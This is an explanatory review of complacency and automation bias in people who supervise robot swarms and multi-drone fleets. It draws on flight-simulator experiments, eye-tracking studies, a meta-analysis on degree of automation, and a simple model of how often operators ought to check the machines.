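# Complacency and automation bias among operators of robot swarms

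## What are complacency, automation bias and a robot swarm?

Complacency and automation bias are two ways people rely too much on automated systems they supervise. A complacent operator doesn't check the system often enough. An operator with automation bias accepts the system's output instead of checking the evidence. Researchers first studied both in people who worked with a single automated aid, for example in aircraft cockpits. A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves while one person supervises the whole group. That person has far more machines to monitor than a pilot with one autopilot, and often can't practically follow each one.

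An operator might sit at a console while forty drones search a hillside for a missing walker. The drones spread out by themselves, scan the ground with heat cameras and send a report whenever their software classifies a shape as a person. Late in the afternoon, one drone reports a person beside a stream, but its camera has picked up a boulder still warm from the sun. The operator can open the picture with one click and see that it shows a boulder.

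If the operator sends the rescue team to the stream anyway, that is a commission error, which means following a wrong report or recommendation although contrary evidence was available. If the drone had sent no picture and no other drone had passed over the spot, the operator would have had nothing to check the report against, and the wasted trip would be due to the drone's error alone. If the operator opens the picture, recognises the boulder and dismisses the report, that is a correct rejection.

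Now suppose another drone flies over the walker himself. Its heat image shows a figure under a tree, but the software fails to flag it, and the operator receives no alert and marks the sector as searched. This is an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. Automation bias is the use of an automated system's output in place of one's own check of the evidence. It can produce either error, because the operator takes an alert as proof that someone is there or the absence of an alert as proof that no one is.

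Complacency means checking an automated system less often, over a whole shift, than its reliability and the seriousness of a failure warrant, so that failures are missed. An operator who opens one picture in five, chosen at random, will on average check one false report in five. Whether that is too few depends on how often the drones are wrong and how serious a mistake would be, so a low rate of checking does not by itself show complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that researchers had typically considered complacency and automation bias separately. The two also require different evidence. An investigator looking for complacency needs a record of the operator's checks and a standard for how many were due, while one looking for automation bias needs to know what evidence the operator could have consulted and what the operator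 did instead.

Reliability is the proportion of cases in which the automation is right, but high reliability does not mean that most of its reports are true. Suppose the drones take 10,000 pictures and the walker appears in ten. The software flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest, or about 100 pictures. It has classified 99% of the pictures correctly, but only nine of the roughly 109 reports that reach the operator are true. An operator who has heard that the software is "99% reliable" and therefore believes each report has misapplied a correct figure. Experimenters who tell participants how reliable the automation is need to specify what the figure measures, such as the proportion of pictures classified correctly or the proportion of reports that are true.

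Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output. An operator may rate the drones as trustworthy but still open every picture because the rescue service's rules require it. Another may distrust the drones but accept their reports because the reports arrive faster than anyone could check them.

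There is some reason to expect trust and reliance to be more closely linked in swarms than in simpler machines. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely in practice, and few operators will ever completely understand forty interacting drones. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance misuse and the rejection of useful capabilities disuse. Calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the automation is, should help an operator avoid both. This link is predicted by theory and still needs to be measured. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reports that surveys are the most widespread method of assessing trust in automation. A survey score alone cannot establish complacency or automation bias, because both terms describe what an operator checks and does.

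### Local rules and collective behaviour

The forty drones on the hillside can coordinate without a leader or a master plan. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, describes swarms as robots that coordinate through local control laws. Each robot responds to its own state and its near surroundings, including its neighbours. The swarm's behaviour emerges from these responses, and no robot contains an explicit description of it.

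Robots can spread out over an area, for example, by following one short rule. Each robot senses the obstacles and other robots near it, moves away from them as if pushed, and repeats. The group expands until the pushes on each robot balance. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment by Howard and others in which 100 robots used this rule to disperse through a realistic office environment and settled into fixed positions. Flocking takes three rules, which Craig Reynolds devised to animate birds in computer graphics: each member avoids collisions, matches the velocity of its neighbours, and stays near the middle of them.

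Small changes to such rules can greatly alter the collective behaviour. In a model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, each individual keeps away from others in an inner zone, lines up with those in a middle zone and approaches those in an outer one. The same individuals mill about loosely, circle in a ring or travel in parallel, depending on the radii of the zones and the starting positions. Someone watching one robot would have trouble telling which of these the group was about to do.

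Local rules can also spread a fault from one drone to others. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article published in The Straits Times, Russian V2U attack drones have coloured wings so that they can recognise their order in a queue of targets. A drone that sees the one ahead of it miss takes over the target, but a drone that merely loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it. The false report from the stream is one machine's mistake, and the operator can resolve it by opening one picture. This second kind of fault arises from how the drones interact, so it may not be visible from any single drone's camera.

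An operator commands a swarm mainly as a whole. Kolling and colleagues distinguish four methods, which often combine:

- switching the robots from one behaviour to another, say from spreading out to gathering at a point;
- changing a parameter of the current behaviour, such as the distance that the drones keep from one another;
- altering the environment, usually virtually, for example by placing a beacon near the stream to which nearby drones respond;
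- steering one or a few robots as leaders, whose movement then influences their neighbours.

With each method the robots themselves work out much of who goes where.

### Swarms and multi-robot teams

In a multi-robot team, each robot reports to the operator separately, and the operator can command each one individually. The robots may have explicit goals, plans and different roles, and each can often do useful work alone. If the rescue service had divided the hillside into forty squares and given each drone its own square and route, the operator would have a multi-robot team.

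Kolling and colleagues express the difference in the notation computer scientists use to describe how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. If n robots act independently and each needs the same attention, the operator's effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). If the robots handle their own interactions and one command serves them all, the effort stays constant, written O(1), however many robots there are. If the robots must coordinate but cannot do so by themselves, as when an operator has several of them push one box, effort grows faster than their number. Real swarms often fall between the first two cases. Kolling notes in the lecture slides *Human-Swarm Interaction* that an operator who splits a swarm into k groups has something like a team of k robots to run.

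This arithmetic applies to directing the robots but not to checking them. The operator on the hillside can redeploy forty drones with one command, but still receives reports from forty cameras. If every report deserves a look, checking takes more work as the swarm grows, even though commanding does not. That gap is one plausible reason why operators might check a swarm too little, but it is an inference from how swarms work, and the experiments have to confirm it.

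Many papers use the word "swarm" loosely, which makes this harder to judge. According to Kolling and colleagues, earlier versions of one influential taxonomy used "swarm" and "multi-robot system" interchangeably. Many experimenters now use "swarm" for four drones that each have their own place on the participant's display. This is a small multi-robot team, and participants can look at each drone, remember which one made a mistake and lose trust in just that one. Such an experiment can show whether people accept a false report from one drone among several, or whether one drone's failure lowers their trust in the others. But the participants never have a collective pattern to judge, so the results can't show whether a person would notice that forty drones had left a gap in their search pattern.

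### What the person is there to do

A swarm coordinates without human help, but Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to have an operator. The operator can recognise and mitigate the shortcomings of the autonomy, supply information that the robots lack, and convey a change of goals. On the hillside, the operator would spot the boulder, pass on from the walker's family that he always keeps to the ridge, and call the drones back when he turns up at home. Barca adds in *A review of human swarm interaction* that a person can answer for decisions when the swarm undertakes high-risk tasks.

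A swarm operator's work is supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Kolling and colleagues would place human-swarm systems at 7 or higher on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale, which runs from full human control at 1 to full machine autonomy at 10.

An operator who leaves a swarm alone may be doing the job well, because intervening does not always improve the swarm's performance. In an experiment described in Kolling's slides, 32 participants directed a simulated swarm that gathered information from targets appearing at random on a map. A simple autonomous swarm scored higher in open terrain, but the participants were useful on complicated maps, where the standard behaviours lost their performance guarantees and people adapted. Some swarms also do better if the operator delays the next command, a property that Sycara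 (2016) calls neglect benevolence.

An operator with little to do may stop following events. Hussein and Abbass warn that under very low workload people become more like observers than supervisors and lose much of their ability to correct failures. They note that earlier work associates a fixed level of autonomy with complacency and a long-term loss of skill. Of the operator's three functions, correcting the autonomy's shortcomings is the most vulnerable, because a fault in the swarm may stay hidden until somebody looks for it, whereas new information and new goals reach the operator from outside.

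### One operator, many drones in 2026

In 2015, Kolling and colleagues wrote that most robot swarms remained in laboratories and simulations. *Trustworthy Swarms*, a 2023 review, described the move into the real world as under way. Since then, a more modest arrangement, a small team of drones under one pilot, has spread fastest in civilian use.

In the United States, such flights need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA describes an expedited waiver process for public-safety bodies that covers flight beyond the pilot's line of sight, over people and over moving vehicles. According to *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"), sponsored content from the drone manufacturer Skydio, the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority followed in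 January 2026, and twelve more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, in March. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that waivers for flight beyond line of sight had until then been based on one pilot per drone, and that the announcement did not include the specific conditions of each waiver.

By both accounts, the FAA's central question about workload was how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without a loss of safety. Skydio's answer is its automation, which plans routes around obstacles and brings a drone home when its battery runs low or its connection drops. The company reports no test of how well pilots notice a fault in one drone while they attend to another. Each airborne drone has its own live video, controls and alerts on the pilot's screen, and a few commands, such as pausing or returning to land, reach the whole fleet at once, so this is a multi-robot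 team with some group commands. In one of Skydio's examples, a second drone only takes over from the first. In others, a single pilot starts four pre-programmed inspections or patrols and watches their progress, which creates a clear opportunity for complacency.

Sunflower Labs, a maker of security drones, has an FAA waiver for one pilot to fly up to six drones, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. The company estimates that six drones in the air at a time could serve at least 18 installations per pilot, because each drone flies for at most eight hours a day. The FAA has also approved one-to-many flight for some delivery and agricultural work, but Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* describes public-safety use as still under case-by-case review, which doesn't quite match Skydio's description of a streamlined process. A general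 rule for routine flight beyond line of sight is due by 7 December 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final text went to regulatory review on 10 July.

Military systems coordinate more like swarms, though most of those in combat are small. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, announced that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on drone swarms. The Straits Times describes a three-drone group from one of them, Swarmer, in which a single operator finds a target with a scout and leaves two bombers to engage it automatically. The group reportedly had its first success that September. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks the drones use to share data are hard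 to scale up.

In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video from its Swarm Forge programme in which several drones hit targets in quick succession. The operator selects a target and the software does the rest. The video is promotional, so it isn't evidence of how often the software fails or whether an operator would notice. In Europe, Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

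Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* as developers of Swarmer's software, make the largest claim about combat use. They say the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They have an interest in the claim, the figure is unverified, and they do not say in how many of those missions one person supervised several drones. In the command centre they describe, the operator assesses what the drones have collected, confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Confirming the target is the same kind of check as opening the picture of the boulder, and a commission error at that step can kill someone.

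## What has research on single automated systems found?

Researchers have mostly studied how people check automation using one machine at a time, usually in a flight simulator. Many of the experiments are more than twenty years old, and students often played the pilots. But the experimenters recorded what participants did as well as what they said about the machine, so the results give a baseline for studying complacency and automation bias in swarm operators.

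### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examines how the reliability of an automated monitor affects a person's ability to catch its failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the routine missed one.

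The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. This measure excludes false alarms, so the experiment covers omission errors but not commission errors. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that performed at the low level throughout, so consistency seems to have mattered more than high reliability. People whose routine gets noticeably worse every so often presumably have a reason to keep monitoring it. The result therefore doesn't prove that people stop watching good automation.

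The researchers also had people monitor the systems without also steering or managing fuel. These participants detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or varied, so the failures were easy enough to see for anyone who was looking. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, since a person who only watches gauges should be more bored than one who is flying the aircraft as well. Competition between tasks is therefore the most likely cause.

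An experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gave researchers their first evidence that complacency harms performance, but it measured complacency indirectly. The team counted the failures that participants detected as a result of checking, rather than the checks themselves. Researchers also dispute whether the participants checked too little or divided their attention sensibly among three tasks.

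### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had automation with people who didn't. If everyone in a study has automation, counting the failures they miss can't show whether they would have done better without it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

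Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They gave most of their attention to a tracking task, using a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. If a student did nothing for ten seconds, the gauge went back to normal and the event counted as missed.

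Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The aid was right 88 times out of 100. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always accurate, so a student who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

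| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses over all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. The experimenters counted any button press, even the wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed something.

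Students followed the aid's six false instructions 65% of the time. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% figure has no comparison group, because a student without an aid has no instruction to follow. It counts every press of the button that the aid recommended, and some of those presses may have been ordinary slips.

In the 1999 paper's experiment, students with the automated aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about eleven more on the events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. According to the paper's abstract, participants without automation outperformed those who had it, but this was true only when the aid failed. Whether the overall gain is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are. Five extra correct responses elsewhere would do little to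 make up for one missed event that led a rescue team to abandon the sector where the walker is lying.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still relied on it when they had better evidence in front of them. On average, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. A questionnaire that asked only about perceived reliability would have made them seem sceptical of the aid. But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66.

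### Two-person crews and professional pilots

Skitka repeated the experiment in a shorter form with 144 students, half as many flights and no unaided group. Forty-eight worked alone, and the rest worked in 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems. On average, the crews followed 3.25 of six false instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. The rates were somewhat lower than in the first experiment, but commission errors were again more common than omission errors. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference to either type of error.

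Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

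Afterwards the same pilots stated on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken this rule in the same session despite knowing it. Some of them may have shut the engine down because they thought this was the cautious choice with a fire warning on the screen, but that explanation conflicts with their answers.

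### Attention as the common cause

Psychologists have offered several explanations for these errors. Aviation Today lists four from Skitka and her colleagues:

- People take shortcuts and choose the way of thinking that costs the least effort.
- They work less hard in a group, and they treat the computer as a member of the group.
- They feel less responsible for a task that they share with it.
- They defer to it as an authority, partly because they assume that computers are smarter than they are.

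These explanations concern motivation and social habits, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey focus on attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they argue that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The operator concentrates on the manual tasks, which won't get done otherwise, and checks the raw information behind the automated task less often. If the automation then misses a fault or reports a false one, the operator may not notice, so the same shift of attention can produce both omission and commission errors.

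The single-task result from 1993 fits this account well, since the missed failures largely disappeared when the competing tasks were removed. The 1999 results fit less well. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided students, but they didn't. They also rated the work as just as difficult. Perhaps they put less effort into the whole session, which would be closer to Skitka's idea of loafing, but they reported as much effort as the unaided students. The two accounts are compatible, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

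It is also unclear what happens just before a commission error. Skitka distinguishes two possibilities. People may act on the automation's message without looking for other evidence, or they may notice the other evidence and discount it. In the hillside search, one operator never opens the picture of the boulder, while another opens it, sees a boulder and sends the team anyway because the software is usually right. Both send the team to the same place, so an experimenter can't tell them apart from a record of button presses alone and also needs to know what each operator looked at. The difference matters because a display that shows the picture automatically might help the first operator but not the second.

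#### The first failure

If people adjust how closely they watch a machine based on their experience with it, they should be worst at catching its first failure after a long run without one. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Until then, everything the operator has seen supports looking elsewhere. The first failure the operator notices gives them a reason to watch more closely, so later failures should be easier to catch.

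The effect is hard to study because each participant can experience only one first failure. An average over several failures mixes that one with later ones, which participants face knowing that the system can fail. The students in the 1999 experiment had six unannounced events and six false instructions among 100. Anyone who caught an early one had a reason to watch more closely, so the average may understate how often people would miss a fault that occurs once in a month of work. It also matters whether participants notice the first failure. A person who sends no team to a sector and never learns that the walker was there will go on trusting the drones.

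The 1993 result is related to the first-failure effect, but participants in 1993 worked with automation that failed repeatedly. Some still became poor monitors when the failure rate was steady, so complacency may not require a perfect record.

#### Expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both naive and expert participants show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That claim is too strong, because one form of training reduced commission errors, but not omission errors, in the experiment with two-person crews.

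Expertise can still make a difference, but studies have found effects in different directions. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists erroneous recommendations from a decision-support system as they read mammograms, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Radiologists' experience may help them recognise a wrong recommendation, whereas pilots' experience may consist largely of flights on which the automation worked. Experience with the task and experience with the automation could therefore have opposite effects, which a study that records only "years of experience" could not separate.

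### More automation, better routine work and worse recovery

In the 1999 experiment, people either had an aid or did not, but real systems can automate much or little of a task. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) statistically combined the results of 18 experiments (a meta-analysis) to study how the amount of automation affects performance.

Their measure, the degree of automation, divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. On the hillside, software that classifies a warm shape as a person automates the analysis. If it also recommends sending the rescue team to the stream, it has moved on to choosing an action, so the degree is higher.

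Because the original papers seldom reported the size of their effects in a form that could be combined, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance. They gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It is +1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

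| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, performance was better while everything worked but worse when people had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, also tended to decline. Workload fell, but the effect was weak and just missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose sharply with more automation.

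In these figures, a breakdown means that the automation stopped completely and the person had to do the task by hand, not that it kept running and produced a wrong answer. When the experiments recorded omission or commission errors, Onnasch and colleagues counted them as signs of poor situation awareness, so the −0.34 mostly concerns how well people cope after a failure they already know about. Someone who is good at noticing a failure can still be bad at taking over, and vice versa.

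Onnasch and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that performance after a breakdown suffers more when a machine moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the tau for routine work rose to +0.68 and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second correlation is very strong, but only two of the six experiments contributed to it, and Onnasch and Manzey, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, co-wrote both. The support is thin, but the hypothesis is plausible because a person who still has to choose the action must keep up with the situation, which should make it easier to take over.

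The pattern did not depend on whether participants were experts or novices, though three of the 18 experiments used experts. It also did not depend on whether participants had other tasks to do, which is surprising given the 1993 result. With so few experiments, either factor could have an effect that the meta-analysis did not detect. The outcomes also differ, because the 1993 participants had to notice failures, while many participants in the meta-analysis had to take over after one.

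Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but they doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges in ways nobody can deduce from experiments on simple systems. They would rather build up knowledge by studying complex systems directly. Their objection has some force for swarms, whose behaviour emerges from the interactions of many robots. The laboratory effects can still suggest what to look for in swarms, even if researchers can't use them to predict how large the effects will be.

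### Following a robot away from the exit

All this work concerns instruments, alerts and recommendations on a screen. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a physical robot in what looked like a fire.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article there. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. On opening the door, the volunteer saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building.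 The volunteer could also leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those mistakes to discourage people from following it. Nobody headed for the entrance they knew, which is striking because people usually do so in an emergency. But the sample was small enough that all 26 could have followed the robot even if one person in ten in the wider population would refuse.

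The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all and tested some variations, presumably with the remaining 16. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Some still followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

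The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but they acknowledge less alarming explanations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they considered that participants may have known they were in no real danger. Participants may also have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and alarm may explain the difference, but so may the use of a real building and a real robot, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

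The experiment's most important limit for understanding swarm operators is that the volunteers were following one robot and were not responsible for supervising it. They had no console or other tasks, and they knew the robot's performance only from a short walk. The experiment supports the idea that people may follow a machine despite visible contrary evidence and a recent failure, but it does not show how often a trained supervisor would do so.

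Such work is difficult to repeat because, as Holbrook (2023) points out, a sham emergency has to convince the participants without endangering them, and an ethics board has to approve it. He and his colleagues have therefore built a virtual-reality test environment. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a study that replicated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality and compared people's behaviour in matched real and virtual buildings. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. The comparison is necessary because people may be braver, or more careless, when they know that the smoke is only an image.

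### Effects that a swarm study could test

The experiments on single systems suggest five things to vary or record when one person supervises a swarm:

- **Reliability.** Operators could work with swarms that make few or many errors. Missed targets and false reports should have separate rates, since they give rise to different mistakes by the operator.
- **Constancy of reliability.** One group could have a swarm with a steady error rate, and another a swarm whose error rate rises and falls around the same average. If the 1993 result carries over, the first group will miss more failures.
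- **Competing tasks.** The same operators could supervise the swarm alone and then while they also answer radio calls or plan a route. A large difference would point to attention, and a small one would suggest that the faults are hard to see in the first place.
- **First failure.** The swarm could work without a fault for a long time before its first one, and the researchers could analyse the response to that fault separately from all later responses.
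- **Expertise.** Experienced searchers who are new to swarms may behave differently from people who have spent months with the same swarm, so the two kinds of experience need separate measures.

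## When is it an error not to check?

An operator can miss a failure even while checking as often as they should. *Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) raised this objection, which applies to any study that infers complacency from missed failures, including the 1993 flight-simulator experiment. A person can look at only one display at a time, so a fault may appear on one while they are rightly attending to another. Suppose a fault shows for ten seconds, and the best schedule, given the operator's other tasks, is to look at that display every 20 seconds. An operator who follows this schedule perfectly will miss half the faults.

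To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. Moray later distinguished three kinds of monitoring: complacent (too infrequent), sceptical (too frequent) and "eutectic" (about right). Researchers can't tell a complacent operator from a eutectic one by counting missed failures.

### Recording where people look

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker. Twenty-four people, six to a group, did the same three tasks, with four gauges to monitor. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automated routine corrected 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. Participants had ten seconds to correct each of the rest. As in 1993, reliability was constant for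 some groups and alternated for the others.

People whose routine was constantly reliable caught the smallest share of its failures and went longest between looks at the gauges. The 1993 team had seen no such difference in looking, but they had only watched videos informally. The rarity of failures can't fully explain the result, because the alternating groups did better even in blocks where their own routine was just as reliable. The constant-reliability group looked at the gauges less but didn't steer or manage fuel measurably better than the others. With only six people in each group, though, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

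In the 1993 experiment, people whose routine was constantly unreliable did about as badly as people whose routine was constantly reliable. In Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, they did about as well as the alternating groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that their procedure differed from the original in some detail they could not find in print. If their result is closer to the truth, a steady failure rate makes people inattentive only when the rate is also low, and the 1993 experiment is weaker evidence that a steady rate alone makes people inattentive.

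In the eye-tracking data, the group that missed the most failures also checked the gauges least often. This seems to count against Moray and Inagaki's argument, but Bagheri and Jamieson sided with Moray. They pointed out that the time between this group's looks grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards that of the other groups, whereas complacency is supposed to develop with long experience of reliable automation. They also found no difference in trust ratings between the groups, though they acknowledged that the test had little statistical power. Across individual participants, however, those who trusted the routine more looked at the gauges less often (a correlation of 0.34 between trust and the time between looks) and caught fewer failures (−0.39).

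Bagheri and Jamieson's argument from timing is not decisive. If complacency means checking less often than the situation warrants, an operator who checks too rarely for half an hour and then improves was still complacent during that time. The constant-reliability group also kept missing more failures than the others after its rate of checking had recovered, so some of its members may have looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed. Bagheri and Jamieson needed an optimal rate of checking for comparison to settle whether the group had checked too little.

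*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004), proposed a way to calculate how a person should divide their looks among three tasks. The researchers scored each task from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure. The scores were the share of automation failures missed, the share of time the aircraft spent outside its target area and the share of time the fuel was outside its limits. In a pilot study, people looked at one task at a fixed pace, set by a metronome, to show how each score depended on the frequency of looks. The researchers then assumed that a person makes at most one look per second and calculated which division of looks would minimize the sum of the three scores.

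The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. Participants could not quite achieve this because they also had to glance at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson used it as a reference point. By this standard, the constantly reliable group looked at the gauges too little, while the alternating groups did not differ significantly from the optimum. By the eighth block, the constantly reliable group monitored about as efficiently as the others. The model therefore provides stronger evidence of complacency in the first hour than in the second.

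The optimal amount of checking was almost the same whether the automation was reliable or not, because the model gives the same score for missing both failures in a block with two as for missing all seven in a block with seven. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that people with reliable automation more often "look for nothing", but in their model such a look lowers the score only through what the person might miss elsewhere. An employer who pays for each missed failure and each hour spent looking would want people to check reliable automation less.

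### A benchmark for the interval between checks

A simple calculation gives the interval such an employer would want. Suppose one check of the swarm costs c, counting whatever the operator can't do in the meantime. Failures arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, and each one costs k for every hour until a check reveals it. If the operator checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure begins on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours and costs kT/2, and with r failures per hour this comes to rkT/2. The total is

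cost per hour = c/T + rkT/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent ones make the second term large. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + rk/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rk))

As an example with invented figures, suppose that a check on the hillside costs 5 units and that one of the drones' heat cameras fails every ten hours on average, so r is 0.1. While the fault lasts, part of the hillside goes unsearched, at a cost of 100 units per hour. The best interval between checks is √(10/10), or one hour, and the total cost is 10 units per hour, half from checks and half from failures.

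Even this ideal operator takes half an hour on average to discover a failure. An experimenter who counted a failure as missed unless the operator found it within ten minutes would record five misses out of six, even though the operator did nothing wrong.

Small departures from the optimum raise the total only slightly. Checking every 90 minutes raises it from 10 to 10.8 units per hour, and checking every two hours or every half hour raises it to 12.5. An investigator can therefore confidently call an operator complacent only when the gap between checks is much longer than the optimum, especially as nobody will know c, r and k exactly.

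Because of the square root, the best rate of checking falls more slowly than the rate of failures. If cameras failed ten times less often, the interval should grow from one hour to about 3.2 hours, so an operator who checked ten times less often would be checking too rarely. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, the reliable routine failed twice per block and the unreliable one seven times. The same rule would let people with the reliable routine wait about 1.9 times as long between checks of the gauges. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that failures persist, whereas those in the experiment disappeared after ten seconds.

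People don't necessarily look more often at less reliable automation. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and divided their gaze about equally among them. If events are equally frequent and failures equally serious on each display, the square-root rule would give the 70% display about 2.4 times as many looks as the 95% one. But an equal division could be close to right by Bagheri and Jamieson's measure, which is the share of failures missed. Whether the participants monitored well therefore depends on what the experimenter asks people to minimise.

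The formula also assumes that a check reveals every failure present. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing a failure, failures last one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval in the hillside example drops from an hour to about 35 minutes. A poor display can therefore make more frequent checks worthwhile, unless the checks reveal so little that the operator should look for another source of evidence.

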